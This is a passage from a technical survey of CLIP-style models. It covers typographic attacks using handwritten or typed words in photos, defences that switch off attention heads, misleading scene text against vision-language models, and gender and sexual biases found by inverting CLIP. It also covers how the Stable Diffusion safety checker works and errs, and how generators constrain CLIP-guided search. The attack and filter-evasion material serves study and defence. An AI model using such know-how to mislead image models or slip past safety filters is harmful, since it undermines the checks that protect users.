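Odds of about 5,000 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 8.5, so the scores differ by only 0.085. If "iPod" scored 0.30, "Granny Smith" would have scored about 0.215, which is above the 0.15 or so typical of an unrelated text. To compare two names, the classifier reduces the whole vector to a single number, the projection onto the difference between the two text vectors, whereas the decoder can use all 1,024 numbers.

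Ramesh and colleagues describe making variations of a photograph by starting from noise computed from that photograph, then adding fresh randomness. The starting noise holds the details that the CLIP vector lacks, so some information about the apple could have reached the decoder that way. Decoding the same vector from unrelated noise would be a cleaner test. Ramesh and colleagues also describe the result in words, without a success rate.

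Other evidence also suggests that a written word does not erase information about the object. Hufe and colleagues used linear probes on photographs with a wrong word printed on them and found that object information still built up gradually across the layers. By the last layer, a second probe named the word correctly more than 99 per cent of the time in every model they tested. The forgetting projection can also recover many objects from the vectors of mislabelled photographs, which would be impossible if the labels had erased that information.

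### Handwritten notes on real objects

The early experiments used a few categories or computer-printed text. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) has 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a handwritten sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". Nine people took the photographs with their own phones, and the set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. Each photograph has a copy with the writing painted over, and another in which a program has typed the same word onto the note.

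The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The first four compare image and text vectors, as CLIP does. The others are vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text.

| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50 | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
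| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Given a choice between the object in a picture and the word written on it, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the word about twice as often as the object, so it did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. Accuracy fell further when the notes were larger, and increasing model size did not consistently make models more robust. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots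 that use CLIP, cites the close agreement between results for typed and handwritten words as a reason for testing the robots with printed stickers.

The training data made a large difference. Among ten OpenCLIP models with the same design, accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68 to 92 per cent. The model trained on an unfiltered web collection reached 88.7 per cent, while one trained only on image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly reached 71.2 per cent. This fits the earlier finding on parrot captions. The amount of training data may also matter. Accuracy was 80.1 per cent with a smaller version of one dataset and 68.4 per cent with a larger one, perhaps because the model trained on the larger one had learned to read better.

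Models that divide the picture into smaller patches also tended to be more vulnerable. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy was 74.7 per cent with patches 32 pixels wide and 69.2 per cent with 16-pixel ones. Smaller patches probably make letters easier to distinguish.

The LLaVA models provide another check on what the image encoder keeps. All of them use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored 33.9 per cent on its own. Accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent when a 34-billion-parameter language model processed the encoder's output, so the encoder must have passed on enough information to identify most of the objects. This information may not all have been in CLIP's single image vector, because LLaVA also receives separate vectors for the patches of the picture.

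### The attention heads that carry the word

The defence that Hufe and colleagues developed switches off the attention heads that attend most to writing. These heads pass information from the patches to a summary vector, the class token, from which the final image vector comes. To find them, the team printed text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that otherwise contained very little writing. For each head, they calculated the share of attention that went to patches with text:

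$$T=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)},$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ in image $x$.

The head with the highest score in ViT-B also attended more to patches when ordinary photographs contained a watermark or copyright notice, so it responds to more than the test text. To check that such heads cause the errors, the team changed how strongly the heads attended to the patches. Reducing this attention weakened the attacks, and increasing it strengthened them. This is better evidence than a high attention score alone, because a head could attend to text without affecting the answer.

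Switching a head off means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The next table gives percentage accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, with and without a wrong word printed on them. The team also tried a simpler defence, in which a program detects and blurs the text before CLIP processes the picture.

| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Wrong word, original | Wrong word, heads off | Wrong word, text blurred | No added word, original | No added word, heads off |
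|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Switching off a few attention heads raised accuracy on the altered photographs by 17 to 22 percentage points and barely reduced ordinary recognition. Accuracy was still 6 to 14 points lower than on clean photographs. The remaining heads may still carry some information about the word, but part of the gap probably comes from letters covering the object, since blurring the text also left a gap of about 4 to 6 points. Blurring was the better defence for every model, but it has to be repeated for each new picture, whereas the heads only need to be switched off once.

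Switching off the heads greatly reduces the model's ability to read: ViT-L's accuracy on a test of cropped words fell from about 66 to 35.5 per cent. This hurts searches for images of documents or signs, but sometimes helps with other tasks. In a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions, added words lowered accuracy on one set of images from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4 per cent.

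Hufe and colleagues point out that their method protects only the class token. The vectors for individual patches can still carry the word to another model, such as LLaVA.

### Vision-language models in 2026

A single unrelated word on a sticky note is a mild attack, so the strong results of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 do not show that later vision-language models have largely overcome the problem. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four models on SCAM and two harder collections. In SceneTAP, a program chooses misleading words and places them where they look natural in the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes misleading text for each image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

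| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF | SELF with the QuISE defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 | 63.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 | 54.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 | 76.7 |

Harder questions explain only part of the low scores on SELF. On a sample of 200 images from each of the three collections, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9 per cent without the misleading text. Their average on SELF must therefore have been at least 67 per cent, even if they made no mistakes on the other two collections. All four models date from 2025 or earlier and three are small, so the largest models of 2026 may do better.

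Lu and colleagues used the same sample to test what gives the text its influence. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent with misleading text. It rose to only 64.6 per cent when they changed the font, lowered the contrast, or slightly blurred, rotated or shrank the words, but to 86.6 per cent when they removed the text, made it unreadable or replaced it with a neutral word such as "object". This shows that letters have little effect by themselves if they no longer suggest a wrong answer. The changes in appearance were mild and left the words legible, so less conspicuous text might still have less effect.

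In a further test, a replacement word's effect depended mainly on whether it was relevant to the question. A colour word could mislead a model asked about the colour of a cloth, but a word unrelated to the question had little effect, whether or not it fitted the picture. The QuISE defence uses this result by replacing suspicious text with two different irrelevant words in turn. It accepts the new answer only if the model gives the same one for both versions of the picture.

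CLIP's image encoder computes an image's vector without any question or label, so a note beside an apple affects the vector in the same way whether someone later searches for fruit or for music players. A vision-language model can take the question into account when it uses writing in an image.

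## Which associations and confusions do the pictures reveal?

A prompt such as "a successful student in university" does not specify the student's sex, clothes or surroundings. An image generated to get a high CLIP score for that prompt will still contain details like these, and they may show what CLIP associates with the words. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* to look for associations in CLIP, including social biases. They inverted CLIP, which means they searched for an image whose CLIP vector lies close to a chosen text vector.

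The method uses no image generator. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels of a picture $x$ to raise

$$\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}s(A_i(x),c)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\,\|x\|_1.$$

The first term is the average CLIP score of $b$ copies of the picture. The program rotates, shifts, rescales and recolours each copy at random and adds noise to about half of them. TV (total variation) penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term penalises large pixel values. A run takes 3,400 steps. The picture starts at 64 by 64 pixels and grows to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and 224 by 224 after 1,800, so the broad layout forms before the fine detail, somewhat as in Direct Ascent Synthesis. Most of the pictures come from OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

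### Blended concepts and large ears

Many of the pictures combine things that rarely appear together. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a recognisable panda at work with chemicals. Ramesh and colleagues had used almost the same prompt to demonstrate unCLIP, which has a trained generator, but this picture was made without one. The quality depends on the CLIP model. Of three ResNet-50 versions, those trained on 12 and 15 million images produced poor pictures, and the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million produced much better ones.

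Other pictures show how CLIP might represent less concrete words. For "an interested person", the search produced a face with enlarged ears, which Kazemi and colleagues take to imply careful listening. For "a person jumping in a park", it produced a blurred figure. Photographs of people jumping are often blurred, so CLIP could easily have learned to connect the two. The ears are harder to interpret. CLIP may connect interest with listening, or with the phrase "all ears", or the search may have enlarged a feature that raised the score only slightly. The paper offers only the picture as evidence, but one could test this by enlarging the ears in photographs of faces and checking whether the score with "an interested person" rises.

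### The student who is nearly always a man

Kazemi and colleagues made 100 pictures from the student prompt, using different random starts, and had another CLIP model, ViT-B/32, label each one "man" or "woman". It labelled 98 of them "man" according to the text and a table, but a figure caption gives the number as 100. The researchers repeated this with nine other prompts, which are shortened here.

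| Prompt | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| A thief, dangerous person, criminal | 96 | 4 |
| A person with a low-paying job | 97 | 3 |
| A person with a high-paying job | 96 | 4 |
| A successful student in university | 98 | 2 |
| A nurse | 0 | 100 |
| A kindergarten teacher | 0 | 100 |
| A midwife | 0 | 100 |
| A firefighter | 99 | 1 |
| A construction worker | 99 | 1 |
| A mechanic | 97 | 3 |

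The pictures showed low-paid people, highly paid people and criminals as men almost equally often, so the student result need not reflect a link between men and success. A simpler reading is that the pictures show a man unless the prompt names an occupation that CLIP connects with women.

The judge is a weak point because it is also a CLIP model, probably trained on much the same captions. Suppose a picture shows a nurse's uniform and a blurred face. A person might say that the nurse's sex is unclear, but the judge must choose between two labels, and if it associates nurses with women, it will probably choose "woman". The label would then reflect the judge's own association. Kazemi and colleagues ran a useful control in which they added "male" or "female" to the prompts, and at least 98% of the labels matched. This shows that the judge doesn't simply follow the occupation, but it still measures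 agreement between two related models. Human labels, with "unclear" as an option, would be better evidence.

### How a maximum exaggerates a lean

Even if every label is right, 98 per cent does not measure how strongly CLIP connects students with men. Suppose that CLIP's training images show men and women equally often, but that 55 per cent of those captioned "a successful student" show a man. The half of the training loss that compares images for a fixed text is lowest when the softmax reproduces such proportions. With a logit scale of 100, a picture of a man would then outscore an otherwise similar picture of a woman by

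$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{55}{45}\approx 0.002.$$

Now suppose a program draws pictures with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, and that the man and the woman are equally likely apart from their scores. The odds of getting the man are

$$\left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{\lambda/100}.$$

The program draws a man 55 per cent of the time at $\lambda=100$, the same share as in the training data, 88 per cent at $\lambda=1{,}000$, and 98 per cent at $\lambda=2{,}000$. A search that always found the highest score would draw a man every time, whether men made up 51 per cent of the training data or 90 per cent.

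In practice, searches don't always reach the highest score, which may be why a few pictures show women. Even so, the percentages mainly indicate the direction of an association and can't show that it is stronger for nurses than for students. Every run maximizes the same score for the same prompt, so 100 runs are not equivalent to a survey of 100 students. To estimate the strength of the association, one could skip the search and compare CLIP's scores for the prompt on matched photographs of male and female students.

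### Sexual content and the checker that finds it

When the prompt was "a successful female student in university", many of the pictures showed bras or partial nudity. Kazemi and colleagues saw this when looking through the pictures, but did not count how many. For celebrities, they made 100 pictures per name and ran them through the safety checker that screens the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It flagged 94 of the 100 pictures for one actress as sexual. The table gives the average number flagged for the five women and for the four men, with the lowest and highest counts in brackets.

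| CLIP model used in the search | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 66 (9–94) | 14 (7–22) |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 17 (6–43) | 11 (1–25) |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 37 (20–53) | 11 (3–19) |

All three models are ViT-B/16, so the differences probably come mainly from the training data. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP's builders need to select that data more carefully, and they cite earlier work that found explicit images in LAION-400M. The counts for some names do not follow the averages. One actress's count rose from 9 with OpenAI's model to 50 with the LAION-400M model, and Brad Pitt's was highest with the LAION-2B model.

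The checker also depends on CLIP. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out its method from the public code, since the developers had not documented it. The checker computes an image's CLIP vector and compares it with 17 fixed vectors that CLIP's text encoder produced from a hidden list of concepts. If the cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker flags the image. The thresholds drop when an image is close to certain "special care" concepts.

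Optimised images can score unusually high with texts that played no part in the search, so thresholds on absolute scores are risky for them. Some of the flagged pictures may therefore contain nothing that a person would call sexual. The checker also makes mistakes on images that nobody optimised against CLIP. Boykis (2022) discusses how it came to censor dolphins. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that the checker agreed with human labels on only 59.0 per cent of 400 generated images, compared with 89.2 per cent for the best of three checkers.

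The checker's errors may also fall more heavily on women. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that, in a test with Stable Diffusion, women appeared in 35 per cent of the original images but received 52 per cent of the checker's "unsafe" labels. Images of women were therefore flagged at roughly twice the rate of the others, though this may be partly because Stable Diffusion drew women more sexually. The evidence of bias is clearer for other detectors. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three on artworks, and two raised significantly more false alarms for women than for men.

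A twofold bias would not explain the results for OpenAI's CLIP, where the average for women is almost five times the average for men. It also would not explain why the checker gives 66 for five women's names with one CLIP model and 17 for the same names with another. However, the checker uses OpenAI's CLIP, so it may respond more strongly to pictures optimised for a related model. The table is fairly good evidence that the models differ, but the exact counts mean little without human labels.

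Kazemi and colleagues also compared text vectors with each other, without a search or a checker. Their list of 11,913 words combined 10,000 common English words with several collections of swear words, insults and names for body parts. The 15 words closest to the actress's name included "sexy", "petite", "hot" and "busty", and more explicit words followed. The words closest to "Leonardo DiCaprio" were mostly men's names and short filler words, with some swearing but nothing explicitly sexual.

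This is the most direct evidence that CLIP connects the actress's name with sexual language. About one in six of the candidate words came from the offensive and anatomical collections, though, and 200 words picked at random would include about 30 of them, so a few obscenities far down a list are not evidence of a connection. "Sexy", "hot" and "petite" also appear near the name of the actor Timothée Chalamet, so some of the association may be with young film stars in general.

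### Why a landscape set off the checker

The checker also flagged pictures made from the prompt "a beautiful landscape", in three attempts that started from different noise. The same happened with a map of Africa and with "a scientist conducting groundbreaking research". Kazemi and colleagues suspected that the landscape prompt might lie close to sexual words in CLIP's space, but its 20 nearest words were harmless, beginning with "landscape", "scenic" and "landscapes". The 20 words nearest to the finished image were almost all insults and obscenities.

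The association therefore seems to have entered during the search. Some geometry shows how this can happen. With all vectors scaled to length 1, one can split the image vector into a part along the prompt's vector $\hat f$ and a part at a right angle to it:

$$\hat g=s\,\hat f+\sqrt{1-s^2}\;u.$$

The image's cosine with any word $w$ is then

$$\hat g\cdot w=s\,(\hat f\cdot w)+\sqrt{1-s^2}\,(u\cdot w).$$

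The search raises $s$ but doesn't directly constrain the direction of $u$. Suppose the image reaches a score of 0.4, and the prompt has a cosine of 0.85 with "landscape" and 0.50 with some insult. The first term then gives "landscape" an advantage of only 0.14. The insult is closer to the image if its cosine with $u$ exceeds that of "landscape" by more than about 0.15.

Real photographs also have a large $u$, because the modality gap keeps their scores low. But CLIP was trained on images like these to place a landscape nearer to its own caption than to unrelated ones. That training doesn't guarantee the same for the unusual images that a search finds.

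The words near the image don't describe nudity very well, either. Nine of the 20 entries contain the letters "head", as in "shithead", and several are racial slurs. A vector far from ordinary images may just be close to rare compound words. CLIP's training data may also have included so many explicit pictures that skin-like shapes raise its score for many prompts, which would support Kazemi and colleagues' view that OpenAI did not curate the data carefully. One test would be to repeat the search with a penalty on sexual content. If the new picture scored equally well, the nudity was incidental to the match.

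Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that biases in such pictures may not appear when CLIP classifies or searches ordinary images. This distinction matters for the actress's name and the landscape because the name, unlike the landscape prompt, was already close to sexual words in CLIP's embedding space before image synthesis began.

### Big kittens and swapped colours

Kazemi and colleagues' last analysis concerns prompts in which word order matters. "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. They conclude that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence. They relate this to an experiment by Yamada, Tang and Yildirim with a picture of a yellow lemon and a purple aubergine. Asked to complete a sentence about the lemon's colour, CLIP chose "purple", probably because the sentence then matched the aubergine as well as the lemon.

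This is compatible with the successful blends, such as "panda mad scientist", where every description belongs to the same figure, so there is little to mix up. Matching properties to objects, which researchers call attribute binding, becomes difficult when a picture has two objects that each have their own properties. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), the image contained a red square and a green circle, and CLIP's attention for the text "a green square" was split between them.

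Ramesh and colleagues found similar confusion with unCLIP, whose decoder draws pictures from CLIP's image vectors. unCLIP did worse on "a red cube on top of a blue cube" than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that does not use these vectors. When they encoded pictures of two objects and decoded the vectors, the new pictures swapped the objects' colours in two examples and did not reliably keep their relative sizes in a third. These reconstructions used no prompt, so the text encoder can't be the only source of the problem. Ramesh and colleagues hypothesise that CLIP's vector does not explicitly record which property belongs to which object.

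The decoder could also be at fault. Ramesh and colleagues had kept its separate caption input in the hope that it would help with binding, but it helped little. The examples were also deliberately difficult. Tests that compare scores avoid these problems because they don't require generating a picture.

### Testing word order without drawing anything

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues gave CLIP photographs, each with two captions that differed only in word order. In 28,748 cases the captions swapped properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP's ViT-B/32 model chose the right caption in 62 per cent of these, where guessing would give 50. In another 23,937 cases the captions swapped the objects in a relation such as "the horse is eating the grass". The paper's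 text gives CLIP's score on these as 63 per cent, but a table in the appendix gives 59. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", CLIP was right 49 per cent of the time.

They also gave CLIP an original caption alongside four scrambled versions. It picked the original 46 per cent of the time on one collection of photographs and 59 per cent on another, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order.

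In a search through 5,000 photographs, CLIP ranked the right one first 30.1 per cent of the time with normal captions and 20.5 per cent of the time when all the words were shuffled. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses from shuffling marginal for most models, which seems too strong for a drop of about a third. Still, most of CLIP's accuracy here evidently doesn't depend on word order.

They argue that training seldom requires anything more, because a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order. CLIP can therefore match almost every pair by checking which things are present. They trained CLIP further on batches that included rearranged captions and similar-looking photographs, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71 per cent on properties and 81 per cent on relations.

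The detailed results suggest that much of NegCLIP's gain may come from recognising implausible captions. Accuracy for "wearing" rose from 47 to 99 per cent, but a caption in which a shirt wears a man sounds wrong even without a picture. For left and right, where both versions sound equally natural, NegCLIP scored 50 per cent. For "behind", accuracy fell from 56 to 29 per cent. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, cite other work that found the benefits of training like NegCLIP's significantly overstated.

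### Newer encoders

Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, built a test that is harder to pass by judging the captions alone. They generated photorealistic pictures of two or three everyday objects in different colours, used other models to filter out faulty pictures, and had each tested model choose between captions that assigned the same colours to different objects. A language model that saw only the captions did little better than chance. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for objects on a white background.

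| Model | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 57.3 | 13.9 |
| SigLIP 2, Giant | 74.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| People | 97.5 | 97.0 |

SigLIP 2, a newer encoder similar to CLIP, does better with two objects but little better than chance with three. It identified the colour of a single object 91.7 per cent of the time, so it can recognise colours but has trouble connecting them with the right objects. NegCLIP reached only 59.5 per cent with two objects, compared with 55.2 per cent for the baseline model.

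Qwen2.5-VL, which processes the image and the question with a language model, handles both swap tests well. But when Sbrolli and colleagues added captions that repeated an object or a colour, such as "a red cube and a red sphere", its accuracy with three objects fell to 31.6 per cent, while people's accuracy stayed at 96 per cent.

Gandhi and colleagues show that newer encoders struggle with long captions partly for reasons other than binding. They tested models including SigLIP 2 on whole captions and on the same facts one at a time. The models did worse on whole captions, but this drop explained only part of their errors. They also got worse at recognising objects, properties and relations as the caption named more of each. The false captions in the tests replaced one item with another instead of swapping two, so the results are only indirect evidence about binding.

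Near-chance accuracy means that CLIP often gives the right and wrong arrangements almost the same score. Guided synthesis will still tend towards whichever scores slightly higher, as it does with men and women. The search may have produced the big kitten because CLIP scores the wrong arrangement higher, or because the two are nearly tied and the search happened to end there. Scoring a drawing of each arrangement against the prompt would show which explanation is right.

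## Did image generators correct CLIP's errors or hide them?

A plain search over pixels with CLIP tends to produce noise-like patterns. Most people who made pictures with CLIP never saw these patterns because they also used an image generator, which made their pictures look far more sensible. The generator may have kept the search away from CLIP's errors, or it may only have made those errors look natural.

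A generator can affect the result in three ways. It may be unable to produce a bad picture, so the search never finds that picture, however highly CLIP would score it. It can make a picture look more natural without making it fit the prompt better. And if its developers trained it on captions, it can match the picture to the prompt itself, so CLIP's score matters less or not at all.

### Score against probability

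For generators that don't take text, one can write the goal of the search as

$$J(x)=s(x,c)+\beta\log p(x).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much the picture's probability under the generator, $p(x)$, counts relative to its CLIP score. When $\beta=1/\lambda$, the picture with the highest $J$ is also the most probable one under the guided diffusion formula given earlier. If a generator can't produce a picture, $\log p(x)$ is minus infinity, and no CLIP score can make up for it.

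This example uses three candidate pictures for the prompt "a blue dog". The numbers are invented, and each log-probability is relative to that of the generator's most probable picture.

| Picture | CLIP score | log p | J at β = 0.0005 | J at β = 0.001 | J at β = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless texture | 0.50 | −300 | **0.35** | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Blue dog | 0.32 | −60 | 0.29 | **0.26** | 0.14 |
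| Ordinary brown dog | 0.24 | −20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | **0.18** |

With the smallest weight $\beta$, the search returns the texture, and with the largest it returns a brown dog, which is more probable but matches only half of the prompt. It returns the blue dog only if $\beta$ is between 0.00075 and 0.002.

A fourth picture could show the same brown dog with a faint pattern that raises its CLIP score to 0.40 and lowers its log-probability only to −25. This picture beats the other three at every weight in the table, and the blue dog doesn't beat it at any weight. The generator's probability can't correct this error because it doesn't depend on the prompt, and a brown dog is a plausible picture even when the user asked for something else.

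### A dog with a cat's score

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) found a real case of this in BigGAN, the generator behind Big Sleep. They started with an input that made BigGAN draw a dog and adjusted it to raise CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. BigGAN had kept the picture natural without correcting CLIP's error.

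They then replaced the plain score with its average over randomly altered copies,

$$s_{\text{aug}}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_A\big[s(A(x),c)\big],$$

where $A$ recolours, shifts or resizes the picture or cuts a piece out of it. With this objective the dog quickly turned into a white cat. The plain score rose about as much as it had in the first search, even though the program was no longer raising it directly. The reverse did not happen: raising the plain score did not bring a similar gain in the average.

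A simple way to see why is to split the effect of a change to the picture into two parts. Let $v$ be the gain from visible features, which survive a shift or a new colour, and $e$ the gain from a fragile pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Then, roughly,

$$\Delta s\approx v+e,\qquad \Delta s_{\text{aug}}\approx v.$$

A search for a high average score across the altered copies has to increase $v$, which also raises the plain score. A search for a high plain score can increase $e$ instead, but most of that gain disappears when the program alters the copies. The split between $v$ and $e$ is only approximate, because some meaningless patterns and written words also survive the alterations.

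Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness in a photograph. A small, calculated change to the pixels raised its plain score considerably while the photograph looked almost identical, but the averaged score resisted this attack. Both examples are illustrations, and neither comes with a success rate. Averaging also smooths the score, which makes it easier for a search to leave its starting point, and this may also partly explain the cat.

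*FuseDream* also gives the search a better start. The program draws 10,000 random BigGAN inputs, keeps the best-scoring few (at most 15), and searches over weighted mixtures of them. The inputs use class vectors that BigGAN learned for ImageNet's categories. When the team started from random class vectors instead, the finished pictures were still noise. As with Big Sleep's collapsed pictures, BigGAN failed to keep the results natural once its inputs were unlike those in its training. Stable Diffusion's decoder, one part of that generator, likewise failed to exclude the unrecognisable image that Freiberger and colleagues found through it.

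BigGAN also prevented the search from producing some good pictures. For "a dog near a boat" the search produced a boat with a dog-like sail, and for "a butterfly near a boat" it produced a butterfly and no boat. Liu and colleagues then had the program make two BigGAN pictures at once, shrink one and paste it onto the other, with a penalty for visible seams. The new pictures contained both objects. CLIP guided the search in both cases, so the missing boat was probably due to BigGAN's limitations and is weak evidence about CLIP's concept of a boat.

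### Asking a model that took no part

A high score from the model that guided the search can't distinguish visible features ($v$) from a pattern that the search tuned to that model ($e$). A score from a held-out model often can, because a second model usually responds to the visible features but not to the tuned pattern.

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison with captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each picture, a model had to pick out the right caption from among 99 random ones. They ran the test once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval model that their search had not used. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

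| Pictures | CLIP as judge | Older model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| Big Sleep | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| FuseDream | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5 | 91.9 |

By CLIP's measure, Big Sleep's pictures matched their captions better than real photographs did, but the older model found the right caption for fewer than a third of Big Sleep's pictures. DM-GAN, a text-to-image generator trained with the older model as a guide, showed the opposite pattern. All three methods scored higher than real photographs on the model they had optimised for, but not on the other.

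*FuseDream* came close to real photographs on the held-out test. It and Big Sleep both use BigGAN, so having a generator can't explain the difference between them. Averaging alone doesn't explain it either, because Big Sleep averages over 128 crops. *FuseDream* also uses more kinds of alteration and a better starting point, but the test doesn't separate their effects. Part of Big Sleep's low figure may also come from its surreal style, since an older model trained on photographs could miss a match that a person would see.

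### Three dimensions as a constraint

Geometry can also provide a constraint, in place of a trained generator. In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to make three-dimensional objects. Each object is represented by a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the colour and density of the material at any point in space. To make a picture, the program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, allowing for material that blocks the view. At each training step, the program makes a picture of the object from a random direction and adjusts the network's weights to raise the picture's CLIP score.

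Every view shows the same object, so a pattern that scores well from only one angle adds little to the overall score. Moving the camera therefore serves the same purpose as shifting and cropping a two-dimensional image. When the program used views from a narrow range of directions, the objects tended to be flat, like billboards.

Consistency between views was not enough, however. With the CLIP score alone, the program filled the whole view with material and left half-transparent patches floating near the camera. Jain and colleagues therefore added a reward for empty space, so that the program in effect maximises

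$$s(x,c)+\beta\min(\tau,\bar T).$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average share of light that passes through the scene, and the reward stops growing once $\bar T$ reaches $\tau=0.88$. This objective has the same form as the score plus a weighted log-probability, except that people wrote the second term by hand. The program also confines the object to a cube and places it in front of random backgrounds, because without those backgrounds the program spreads a thin haze over the scene.

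To test these constraints, the team guided the search with one CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and had two other models match each object to its caption from a camera height that the search had not used. These were OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and LiT, a similar model trained on 3.6 billion captioned images. With a basic radiance field, ViT-B/32 matched 31 per cent of the objects to the right caption and LiT matched 11 per cent. Adding the reward for empty space lowered both figures slightly, but combining it with random backgrounds raised them to 44 and 26 per cent. A better network design and the cube raised them to 65 and 39 per cent.

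These constraints contain no information about the captions, yet they more than doubled the share of objects that a held-out model could identify, so they improved more than the objects' appearance. They ruled out haze and floating patches, which left the search with fewer ways to raise the score without building the object.

A second comparison, which varied both the guide and the judge, shows that the errors did not disappear. Its figures are again percentages of correct matches.

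| Model used in the search | Judge: CLIP ViT-B/32 | Judge: CLIP ViT-B/16 | Judge: LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 35.6 |
| LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| None (real photographs) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |

Each model matched generated objects to their captions more often than it matched real photographs only when the objects had been made with that same model. Objects made with ViT-B/32 do almost as well as photographs when scored by ViT-B/16, but much worse when scored by LiT. OpenAI trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 on the same data, so they are likely to share some errors.

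Jain and colleagues also ran the search for up to ten times longer than usual, using LiT to guide it and CLIP to judge the results. Averaged over 79 prompts, LiT's score kept improving throughout, but accuracy as judged by CLIP began to fall after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The objects gained detail, some of it unrealistic, including text floating in the scene. Because the team couldn't tell from LiT's score when the search had gone too far, it stopped at 10,000 steps for its measurements.

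### Two ways to guide GLIDE

Unlike BigGAN, VQGAN and the radiance field, GLIDE, the OpenAI system that Nichol and colleagues built, was trained on captioned images. Its main part is a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters that estimates $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of a picture given a caption. A second model enlarges its pictures from 64 to 256 pixels across. Samples from such a model often follow the caption only loosely, and the team compared two ways to strengthen the caption's effect.

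One method was CLIP guidance using a CLIP model trained on noisy images. Its image encoder also receives the current noise level, so it can account for how much of the picture is still unresolved.

The other, classifier-free guidance, doesn't use CLIP. Late in training, the team replaced 20 per cent of the captions with an empty text, which taught the same network to predict noise with or without a caption. To make a picture, the program asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

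$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big].$$

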